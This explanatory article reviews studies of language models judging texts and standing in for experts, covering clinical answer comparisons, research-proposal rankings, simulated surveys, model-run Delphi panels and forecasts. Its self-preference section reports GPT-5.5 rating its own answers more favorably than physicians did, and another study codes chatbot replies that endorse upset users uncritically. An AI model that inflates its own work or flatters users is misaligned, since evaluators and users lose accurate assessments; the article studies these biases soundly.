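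For each of the 12 lists, the model compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 questions, and answers each question three times in separate conversations. The total is 12 × 30 × 3 = 1,080 requests. That is too many for a human specialist, but each specialist on the panel can receive one of the 12 lists, so that order effects largely cancel across the panel.

Asking both ways allows the researcher to separate the judgement from the order effect. Suppose the model says that safety is 5 times as important as cost, but with cost named first it says that cost is 1/3 as important as safety. If a is its underlying ratio of safety to cost and b is the factor by which it favors whatever comes first, then

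ab = 5 and b/a = 1/3.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a² = 15, so a is about 3.9. Multiplying them gives b² = 5/3, so b is about 1.3. The researcher enters a in the matrix and reports b. Reporting b matters because a model that answers 5 both ways has an a of 1, exactly like one that considers the two criteria equal. Only its b of 5 reveals that it was favoring whichever came first. (The calculation assumes that the order effect is the same both ways, which can fail near the ends of the 1 to 9 scale.)

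Averaging the three runs for each list, with the geometric mean, produces 12 matrices and therefore 12 rankings. An invented result might look like this, with each cell showing how many of the 12 lists put the criterion in that place:

| Criterion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Cost | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
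| Noise | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Traffic | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Smell | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Jobs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5.6 |

The city could rely on the model to rank safety first and jobs near the bottom, but not on its order for noise and traffic, and a single run would not have shown this uncertainty.

The same 12 rankings can show whether list order causes the spread. If order has no effect, the criteria at the top of the list will average a rank of 3.5, because each criterion takes a turn there. A model that ranked only by list order would average 1 at the top and 6 at the bottom. If the averages are all near 3.5 and rankings from repeated runs of the same list differ as much as rankings from different lists, the spread is probably random noise, and more runs will reduce it. If the averages rise steadily down the list, more runs in a single order would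 make the ranking look more precise without correcting it.

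## Choosing the better of two texts: models against specialists

A judge comparing two texts has to read both and may need specialist knowledge to see which is better. People use language models to make these comparisons on a large scale, mostly to rank other AI systems by their answers.

A model judge usually receives one prompt with the original question, two answers labelled A and B, the criteria and a list of permitted verdicts. It writes a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning. A program repeats this for hundreds of pairs, randomises or swaps the positions to limit order effects, and counts the wins. Some judges instead score one text at a time, and the comparison follows from the scores. The program can then use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score s:

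score = Σ s × P(s).

If the model gives a 10% probability to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the text scores 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

Using language models to judge pairs of texts became popular after Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people, mostly graduate students, more than 80% of the time on general chat. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), later studies found that agreement varies with the task and with the people's expertise.

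### Physicians and models on the same clinical answers

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising US physicians and three models judge the same pairs of answers. The answers were to 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool, during one week in June 2026. One question was how soon after a birth to repeat a blood sugar test in women with prediabetes. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered every question.

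Each physician received questions from their own specialty. For each question, a computer drew two of the four systems at random and showed their answers side by side, in random order, with identical formatting and no system names. The physician marked on a five-point scale which answer was better in accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. This produced 1,156 comparisons. In the main analysis, physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations.

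GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. Their prompt told them to act as an expert US physician and listed the same five criteria. The models ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with more.

Feng and colleagues ranked the systems by win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. In the physicians' judgements of accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria.

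The model judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best but differed from the physicians on the other places. Feng and colleagues report this as a Kendall's tau averaged over the criteria. Four systems make six pairs, so five criteria give 30 pairs in all, and each average corresponds to a number of pairs that the judge put in the physicians' order:

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
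|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |
| The three models as a group | −0.07 | 14 |

Random rankings would average 15 of 30. A judge that puts OpenEvidence first on a criterion gets at least three of that criterion's six pairs right, so one that does this on all five criteria gets at least 15. GPT-5.5 and the group both scored below 15, so each must have preferred another system on at least one criterion.

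With only four systems, these coefficients are imprecise. A random order has a tau of 0.33 or more 38% of the time. The five criteria are also not five independent tests, because a physician who finds an answer accurate will probably also find it useful. Some of the disagreement is about near ties. Claude and Gemini were 0.6 points apart on accuracy, far less than the margin of error, so a judge that swapped them made no real mistake. But GPT-5.5 was clearly last on every criterion, so a judge that ranked it higher contradicted a result that the physicians as a group were fairly sure of.

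Individual physicians were much less consistent. Two physicians who judged the same pair came within one point of each other about three quarters of the time, but that is a loose standard for agreement on a five-point scale. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 on verifiability. We can therefore hardly expect a model to match any one physician closely. Rankings of systems are a fairer test, because random differences between physicians largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

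The physicians' ranking has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. But those without accounts also ranked OpenEvidence first, as did physicians judging a separate set of questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark. Feng and colleagues describe a June 2026 study with the opposite result, in which general models ranked ahead of specialised tools. In that study, 12 physicians scored each answer separately against a fixed rubric. The specialists' ranking, like the models', can therefore depend on how researchers ask for it.

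When one system is well ahead, judges may agree on the winner but disagree about the rest. Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*, compared their system for writing supportive replies to people in distress with several alternatives. Three model judges, five raters with graduate training in psychology and 50 people who had sought support all preferred it overall. But the model judges disagreed about the size of its lead. When the system ran on Gemma 4, it beat a simple prompt in 62%, 83% or 86% of comparisons, depending on the judge. This may not matter to a developer choosing which version to release, but it would matter to one deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost.

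### Self-preference

GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favorably than the physicians did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. This is self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favor its own text. Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't prevent it, because the model's style remains. DeShong and colleagues summarize research that found model judges can recognize their own writing. Later work linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge might also favor text from other models with a similar style.

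A judge may be biased toward its own text if it favors that text more than other judges do. A high score alone doesn't prove bias, since the text may be good. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6, a gap of 2 points. If an unrelated judge gives the same answers 7 and 6, a gap of 1, the extra point is a sign of self-preference.

DeShong and colleagues applied this kind of test to five judges, which scored two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. None of the judges favored its own model family, or the source of the training data, by enough to meet the criterion, so self-preference doesn't appear in every comparison. No dental hygiene expert graded the answers, so the study can't show whether the judges' scores were right.

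In the clinical study, length could partly explain why GPT-5.5 rated its own answers more favourably than physicians did. Its answers were the shorter ones in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. A judge that favoured shorter answers would have ranked GPT-5.5 higher even without recognising its own style.

The model judges also reported larger differences between the systems than the physicians did, which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included instructions to use the full scale and to keep ties for truly indistinguishable answers. The physicians' form, as Feng and colleagues describe it, had no such instructions.

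### Research proposals

AI safety researchers can lose months by choosing a poor project, and they usually cannot check the choice in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test's designers haven't thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

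Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other discussion pair had the same preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%, but it was 68% when the researcher was still strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only those confident preferences, dropped pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs.

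Baig and colleagues estimate that people would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. Many pairs combine proposals from two different questions, which the same people had not always scored. The researchers therefore drew each proposal's score at random from one of the two people who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement with the labels was 83%.

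The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 was the best, and none of the others was clearly better than chance. The 60% is less impressive than it looks because it is the best of 19 results. If 19 independent judges each guessed on 92 pairs, at least one would reach 60% roughly four times in ten. However, luck less easily explains why Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

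A large part of Fable 5's errors came from a few pairs. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% over all 92, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question, which is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs the models focused on how well each proposal answered the question, although the instructions told both models and people not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs out of 18, so their errors came partly from applying a standard they had been told to ignore.

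Being good at other tasks did little to help models choose the better text. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so smaller differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

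The researchers' preferences may not be the best standard, either. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Checking predictions against experimental results would avoid relying on anyone's preferences, but it would test something narrower. A model can predict well which experiment will succeed and still disagree with researchers about which one is worth doing.

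### Where models come close to specialists

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, got a much better result on a similar task. They had developed a way to generate unusual research ideas and wanted a GPT-5.5 judge to make thousands of comparisons that they couldn't afford to give to experts. To check the judge, they recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of research reports written by an automated system, with five people judging each pair.

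GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs of texts. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the model follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does. That may be true, but with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%.

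A simple calculation makes this study easier to compare with *TASTE*. Suppose each expert independently picks the consensus choice with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 0.58, q must be 0.70. A judge that picked the consensus choice every time would therefore agree with a random expert 70% of the time, and GPT-5.5's 68% is almost that. For *TASTE*, 0.77 gives a q of about 0.87, so a judge that always followed the consensus would score about 87%, far above the 60% that Fable 5 reached. (The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, so these figures are rough.)

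Models can also be closer to specialists than ordinary people are. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Raters then looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing, reframing (suggesting another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer about what happened and who was to blame). Two raters with clinical training coded 60 replies. Two models and 94 members of the public coded the same replies and some others. The table shows their agreement as weighted kappa:

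| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The public's average and the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| The two models | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Both models were closer than the public to the trained raters on all three behaviours. The difference matters most for endorsing, since a reply that agrees with everything an angry person writes may make matters worse. By majority vote, the public noticed only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters marked. The public also found replies written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less. A company that tested its chatbot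 only by asking users which reply they preferred would miss these differences in behaviour.

Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models did better than the two trained raters on endorsing, even though the models' figures were 0.63 and 0.65 and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. The models were compared with an average, which contains less random error than one person's ratings. *Beyond Better Ideas* handles this problem in a study of research proposals by comparing both the model judges and the individual reviewers with the same panel's combined verdict. Another limitation is that the emotional support study had only two trained raters, and the 95% confidence interval for their agreement on endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

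The evidence from news summaries is weaker. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had already rated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The models' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On coherence and consistency, this was lower than the experts' agreement with one another.

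On fluency, agreement with the experts was worse than chance, at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Crowd workers scored −0.39, so only Qwen was closer to the experts than they were. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it called for summaries without formatting problems. Every summary in the collection was in lower-case letters, which the models may have penalised and the experts ignored.

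Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of each model's internal state just before it gave its score. On fluency, agreement with the experts rose to 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The models therefore contained at least some of the information needed to match the experts, but their scores did not reflect it. The classifier had an advantage, though, because it learned from 1,280 expert ratings how these particular experts used the scale, while the models had only a written rubric. Even so, on consistency, Gemma's ordinary score matched the experts better (0.64) than the classifier did (0.56).

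### Why the results differ

GPT-5.5's ranking of clinical systems bore little relation to the physicians' ranking, but its judgements of research reports came close to the experts' consensus. A model's agreement with specialists in one study is therefore a poor guide to its agreement with specialists in another.

The level of human agreement explains part of the difference. The experts who compared research reports agreed with one another so rarely that a model could hardly do much worse. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people agree, which made the models' errors much easier to see. If they had kept all their original comparisons, a model that guessed would have looked about as good as a researcher. Low human agreement can therefore make a model look expert when the question has no settled answer.

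Expertise also affects agreement, but models don't always agree less with more expert raters. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the models came closer to clinically trained raters than the public did. A likely reason is that the study put the specialists' knowledge into written definitions, with the help of a clinical psychologist, and asked whether each behaviour was present. A model can apply such definitions to thousands of replies. The public received an adapted version of the definitions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. By contrast, a physician deciding which answer is more useful, or a researcher deciding which project is worth doing, draws on experience that a short list of criteria doesn't contain.

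Researchers could easily test this explanation by asking physicians why they preferred one answer, adding those reasons to the judge's prompt, and checking whether its ranking of new answers moved closer to the physicians' ranking. Baig and colleagues tried something similar by showing models examples of researchers' preferences. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, a shortcut that would fail with a new researcher.

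Self-preference can affect a ranking only if the judge, or something that writes like it, wrote some of the competing texts. In the clinical study, each model judged its own answers against those of others. In the emotional support study, neither judge had written the replies. In *TASTE*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so self-preference could not favor one proposal over another and can't explain the Claude models' poor scores.

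### Why more judges may not help

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and average their verdicts. This works well when the judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose there are k judges whose errors all have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth

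k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4. The effective number grows very slowly as more judges join:

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | no limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand judges are therefore worth less than two independent ones. The same formula applies to human panels, since physicians who trained in the same hospital may also share mistakes.

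The emotional support study allows a rough estimate of ρ. The two models agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the trained raters, which suggests that they made some of the same errors. A partial correlation measures this by removing the part of the models' agreement that comes from each of them matching the trained raters. For endorsing, treating the kappas as correlations gives

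(0.75 − 0.63 × 0.65) / √((1 − 0.63²)(1 − 0.65²)) ≈ 0.58.

The results for soothing and reframing are 0.54 and 0.60. Two such judges provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The true values are probably somewhat lower than 0.54 and 0.60, because whenever the trained raters made a mistake, both models would seem to err in the same direction. The sample is also small, and other models and tasks could give quite different values.

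Even with a large effective number of judges, averaging removes only random error. If every judge gives longer texts one extra point, the average score for those texts is also one point too high, however many judges there are.

In the clinical study, the group of three models had a tau of −0.07, lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone and lower than the average of the three individual taus (0.18). Self-preference may explain why pooling lowered the tau. If each model overrated its own answers, the pooled ratings would be inflated for every system except OpenEvidence, which the physicians preferred. A judge that gives extreme ratings can also outweigh more moderate judges in an average, and GPT-5.5 rated itself very favorably. Feng and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but a simple check would be to leave each model out of the panel when its own answers are judged.

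DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did. Mixing families probably helps because the models differ more in their training, which lowers the correlation ρ between them. At a correlation of 0.1, four judges would give about as much information as three independent ones.

However, low agreement among models doesn't guarantee that their average will match people's judgements. The eight models that Ai and colleagues tested as judges of advertisement placement agreed little with one another, and their preferences differed systematically from those of the human annotators, who were not specialists. Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on part of their human data. It predicted people's choices on the remaining conversations more accurately than any of the eight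 much larger judges.

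## Expert questionnaires and group estimates answered by models

Researchers have also had models answer questionnaires in place of security analysts, clinicians, finance chiefs and economists.

### Six security professionals and their simulated counterparts

Giarimpampa and colleagues tested models in three ways as stand-ins for staff of security operations centres. In the first test, six professionals (two managers, two analysts and two specialists) filled in a questionnaire about how their centres used AI. Each of six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models) then answered it as six personas with matching jobs, experience and industries. Ten runs gave 60 completed questionnaires per model, and the researchers kept each persona's most frequent answer or median rating.

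The models' answers had low similarity to the professionals' throughout, and zero similarity in most cases. It is hard to tell how bad a zero is, because the paper gives the range of its similarity scores as 0 to 1 in one place and −1 to 1 in another. The professionals also disagreed widely among themselves, so a model had to predict individual answers rather than a consensus. But a job title and an industry don't reveal whether someone's employer has bought an AI tool, and the models mostly defaulted to moderate answers that resembled general best practice. Six people are too few to measure the size of the gap, but even with a panel of 600, the models would still lack the information to predict individual answers.

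The second test checked only whether the models could match a group's totals. An earlier study had reported how 20 practitioners answered questions about security alarms. Each model produced answers for 20 invented practitioners ten times, and its totals were nearly the same each time. Whether they were close to the real totals depended on how the researchers measured the distance.

They used two measures. If h is the share of people who chose an option, p the model's share and m the average of the two, then

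Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ h log₂(h/m)

chi-square divergence = Σ (p − h)² / h.

Both are 0 for identical distributions. The chi-square divergence divides each squared error by the human share, so an error on a rare option counts heavily. Suppose the 20 practitioners and a model answer a question with three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 12 | 7 | 1 |
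| Model | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.04, which the paper would report as a similarity of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The chi-square divergence is 0.47, and 95% of it comes from option C. The paper converts the chi-square divergence into a score with 1 / (1 + χ²), which gives 0.68.

Neither score is easy to interpret. Dividing the answers equally among the three options would still give a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.89, so 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. The chi-square score is too sensitive to single answers. If the one practitioner out of 20 who chose C had chosen A instead, the human share for C would be zero, the divergence would be infinite and the score would fall from 0.68 to 0. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models got the overall shape roughly right but gave too much weight to rare answers. That error would matter to a company deciding whether a rare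 problem deserves a budget, and the company would learn more from the two sets of percentages than from either score.

The third test used yearly surveys of security centres that the SANS Institute, a training organisation, published from 2017 to 2025 (except 2020). The researchers added the older GPT-3.5-turbo to the six models. The models' answers matched the practitioners' poorly in every year, even on the Jensen-Shannon score, and did not follow the changes in the practitioners' answers.

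This test also gives evidence about leakage, which occurs when a model's training data contain the answers it is supposed to predict. If the models had memorised the published surveys, they should have matched them more closely for the years before their training ended than for later years. They didn't, so leakage probably helped them little.

All the models are now old, and the Llama models were small even for their time. A current model would probably have more information about how the profession has changed, especially with web search, which the researchers turned off. It still wouldn't have information about what happens inside one person's workplace. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to try out a questionnaire and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace the respondents.

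### Consensus statements that the model may have read

Leakage is a more serious concern in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, in which two Google researchers, Speed and Metwally (2025), tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took statements from six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain, and had Gemini rate its agreement with each from 1 to 5. In their discussion, they report that Gemini matched the experts on 84% of 32 items, but in their abstract and results they report 95%, or 38 of 40. The tables in their appendix list 53 items and mark 46 (87%) as aligned. The 84% may leave out the insomnia items, since 27 of the 33 items on other subjects were aligned.

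Whichever figure is right, the test was too easy. The experts agreed with 52 of the 53 statements and were divided on the other. A respondent who answered "agree" every time would have matched the direction of their opinion on 52 items, one more than Gemini did. Consensus documents mostly contain statements that experts endorsed, so a useful test would need to include some they rejected.

The training data could easily have contained the answers, because all six documents came out between 2017 and 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro. Speed and Metwally told Gemini to use only public sources from before each panel's work, but an instruction can't remove what a model has already learned. In one case Gemini seems to have followed the instruction, since it did not name a concussion test that came out just after the cut-off date, but a document can influence a model's rating without being named.

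Even without leakage, agreement on advice such as avoiding bed rest for back pain mainly shows that Gemini can report an established view, because that advice appears in so many texts. People usually convene a panel because there is no established view yet.

Speed and Metwally also asked six sleep clinicians to rate 20 insomnia statements, and Gemini matched the direction of the majority on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed and the clinicians treated with caution. Gemini had been neutral about the same pills in the earlier test. Nobody had published the clinicians' ratings, but the statements came from work on a 2024 consensus that both the clinicians and Gemini could have known.

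Leakage is less likely to explain Gemini's agreement with experts on a new questionnaire about strength training, where it differed from six senior experts on only four of 159 items. But Gemini had helped to draft the questionnaire, and a single facilitator judged whether its answers matched the experts'. On 94 of the items, the experts' ratings varied but their explanations named the same conditions, and such a conditional consensus is hard to contradict. Speed and Metwally propose using a model to support a small expert panel, not to replace it.

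### A Delphi study run entirely by models

In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), models replace all the participants in a Delphi study, including the mediator. A human study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. With GPT-5.1, a two-round study of ten questions about ransomware took about 11 minutes and cost about 11 US dollars. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers write down the quantity to estimate, the assumptions and the evidence.
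2. They create five virtual experts by giving one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each virtual expert reads the evidence and separately gives a best estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
4. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone or recommending a number.
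5. Each virtual expert reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
6. A program combines the final estimates, for example by taking the mean or the median.

The method is meant to estimate quantities that nobody can observe, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested it on known ones. They took three public benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one agent's success rate, and had a panel estimate it from the others. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' mean rate.

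Memory doesn't explain this accuracy. Part of one benchmark, Cybench, was old enough to have been in the training data, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its results without any context, GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 points on average and Opus by 13.4. In the estimation task, their errors were 4.5 and 4.9 points, and rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7, for agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

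The tests used only one round, however, so they measured how well five personas estimate separately and not whether exchanging arguments helps. Predicting an agent's score from a list of similar agents' scores is also much easier than estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack. The plausible ranges were too narrow to serve as confidence intervals, since they contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

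Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one, two expert panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in creating malware with help from models of different ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by 5.0 percentage points on average. But the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B's. If the original study had recruited only Panel B, the same estimates would have seemed much further from expert opinion.

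The ransomware study shows how feedback can make a panel worse. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts took the question to be how much a paying victim would pay when attackers have help from a model. The wording also allowed another reading, and four of the five virtual experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The one Opus persona with the intended reading first answered $575,000 for the least capable model. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000, it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona noticed that the others had probably read the question differently and kept its answer.

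Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, all ten virtual experts gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz say an advantage of the method is that they could trace the error through the models' written reasoning and rerun the study cheaply. That is an advantage, but they could tell something was wrong because they had a human panel's answers for comparison. Researchers with only the Opus panel would have seen its estimates converge and might have taken that as a good sign.

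Convergence was a poor sign of accuracy. After feedback, the average difference between personas on the same model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference between models given the same persona fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the differences between models.

In the remaining study, Lorenz and Fritz compared two models with a panel of 22 scientists, whose estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea were published by Bamber and colleagues in 2019. For 2050 under strong warming, the scientists' median was 120 millimetres, while both models' medians were about 65. The published answers could have been in the training data, but the models evidently didn't copy them. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by another 11%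 to 28%. This took them further from the scientists' estimates under strong warming, but the scientists hadn't seen those observations, and it will be decades before we know which estimates were closer.

### Finance chiefs and their earlier answers

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) found that GPT's expectations for the stock market correlated with those in surveys of investors and chief financial officers (CFOs) about as well as existing survey measures did. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) tested whether a model can also predict an individual CFO's answer. GPT-5.4 played the CFO of a named public company on a given date and rated its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model received a profile of the company and up to 12 of the CFO's earlier answers. It could also search the web but was told to ignore anything from after the survey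 date. Graham and colleagues compared its ratings with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025.

The CFOs' earlier answers mattered most. GPT-5.4's ratings explained 10% of the variation among CFOs with no earlier answers, 33% among those with one to three and 49% among those with more. Since CFOs who answer often may be more predictable, the researchers also varied the information in the prompt for a fixed set of 3,594 responses. The company profile and web search together explained 10% of the variation, the CFO's earlier answers alone explained 31%, and everything together explained 38%.

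Giving the model a CFO's earlier answers also restored most of the variety that models usually lose. Within a quarter, GPT-5.4's ratings had 90% of the spread of the real ones for CFOs with a history, but only 26% for first-time respondents. Its rating still helped to predict a CFO's answer after the researchers controlled for the previous quarter's answer, so the model was not just copying. It did much worse on a concrete business figure, as its forecasts of what CFOs would say about their own company's revenue growth explained only 7% of the variation.

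These results suggest that a model could fill gaps in a survey, for example when a regular respondent misses a quarter. They give little support for replacing the survey, because the model depends on people continuing to answer it. Graham and colleagues expect the model's accuracy to deteriorate if people stop responding.

The study is better protected against leakage than most. The survey never publishes individual answers, and Duke University's agreement with OpenAI excludes them from training. The model could still have used its knowledge of later events. Graham and colleagues checked this for early 2020, with a cut-off date of 14 February. They found no drop in optimism ahead of the pandemic, which is reassuring, but the check covers only one quarter.

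Leakage is more likely for the group averages, because the survey publishes quarterly reports that the model could have been trained on or found online. GPT-5.4's quarterly averages followed the CFOs' averages much more closely than a consumer sentiment index and economists' growth forecasts did, perhaps partly because of leakage. But access to these reports can't explain how the model distinguished more optimistic from less optimistic CFOs within the same quarter.

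### Economists' forecasts and what happened next

Inflation forecasts, unlike a CFO's optimism, can be checked against what happened. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. Nearly 60 human forecasters answer a typical round. GPT-4o answered each round as 2,368 different personas, mostly economists, and the researchers compared both the median of these forecasts and the human median with the actual figures.

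Only the last six rounds came after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The average errors in those rounds, in percentage points, were:

| | GPT-4o, current year | Forecasters, current year | GPT-4o, next year | Forecasters, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDP growth | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
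| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o was closer in four of the eight comparisons, the forecasters were closer in two, and two were ties. This is a good result for a model that was already dated. But the six rounds cover at most two years of economic results, so the table can't show whether GPT-4o or the forecasters are better in general.

Iadisernia and Camassa also counted how often each side was closer, and reported every difference as significant at the 1% level. Six rounds are too few to support that, because even a side with no advantage would win all six about one time in 64. Some reported shares, such as 28%, are impossible with six rounds, so the calculation apparently counts each persona separately.

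The personas were far from independent. Their forecasts of current-year inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasters. Leaving the persona out of the prompt changed the average error by only 0.01 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The synthetic panel was therefore close to a single forecaster asked thousands of times. In a similar test on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, personas did improve accuracy, as Iadisernia and Camassa note. Those personas described the backgrounds of actual participants, which may explain the difference.

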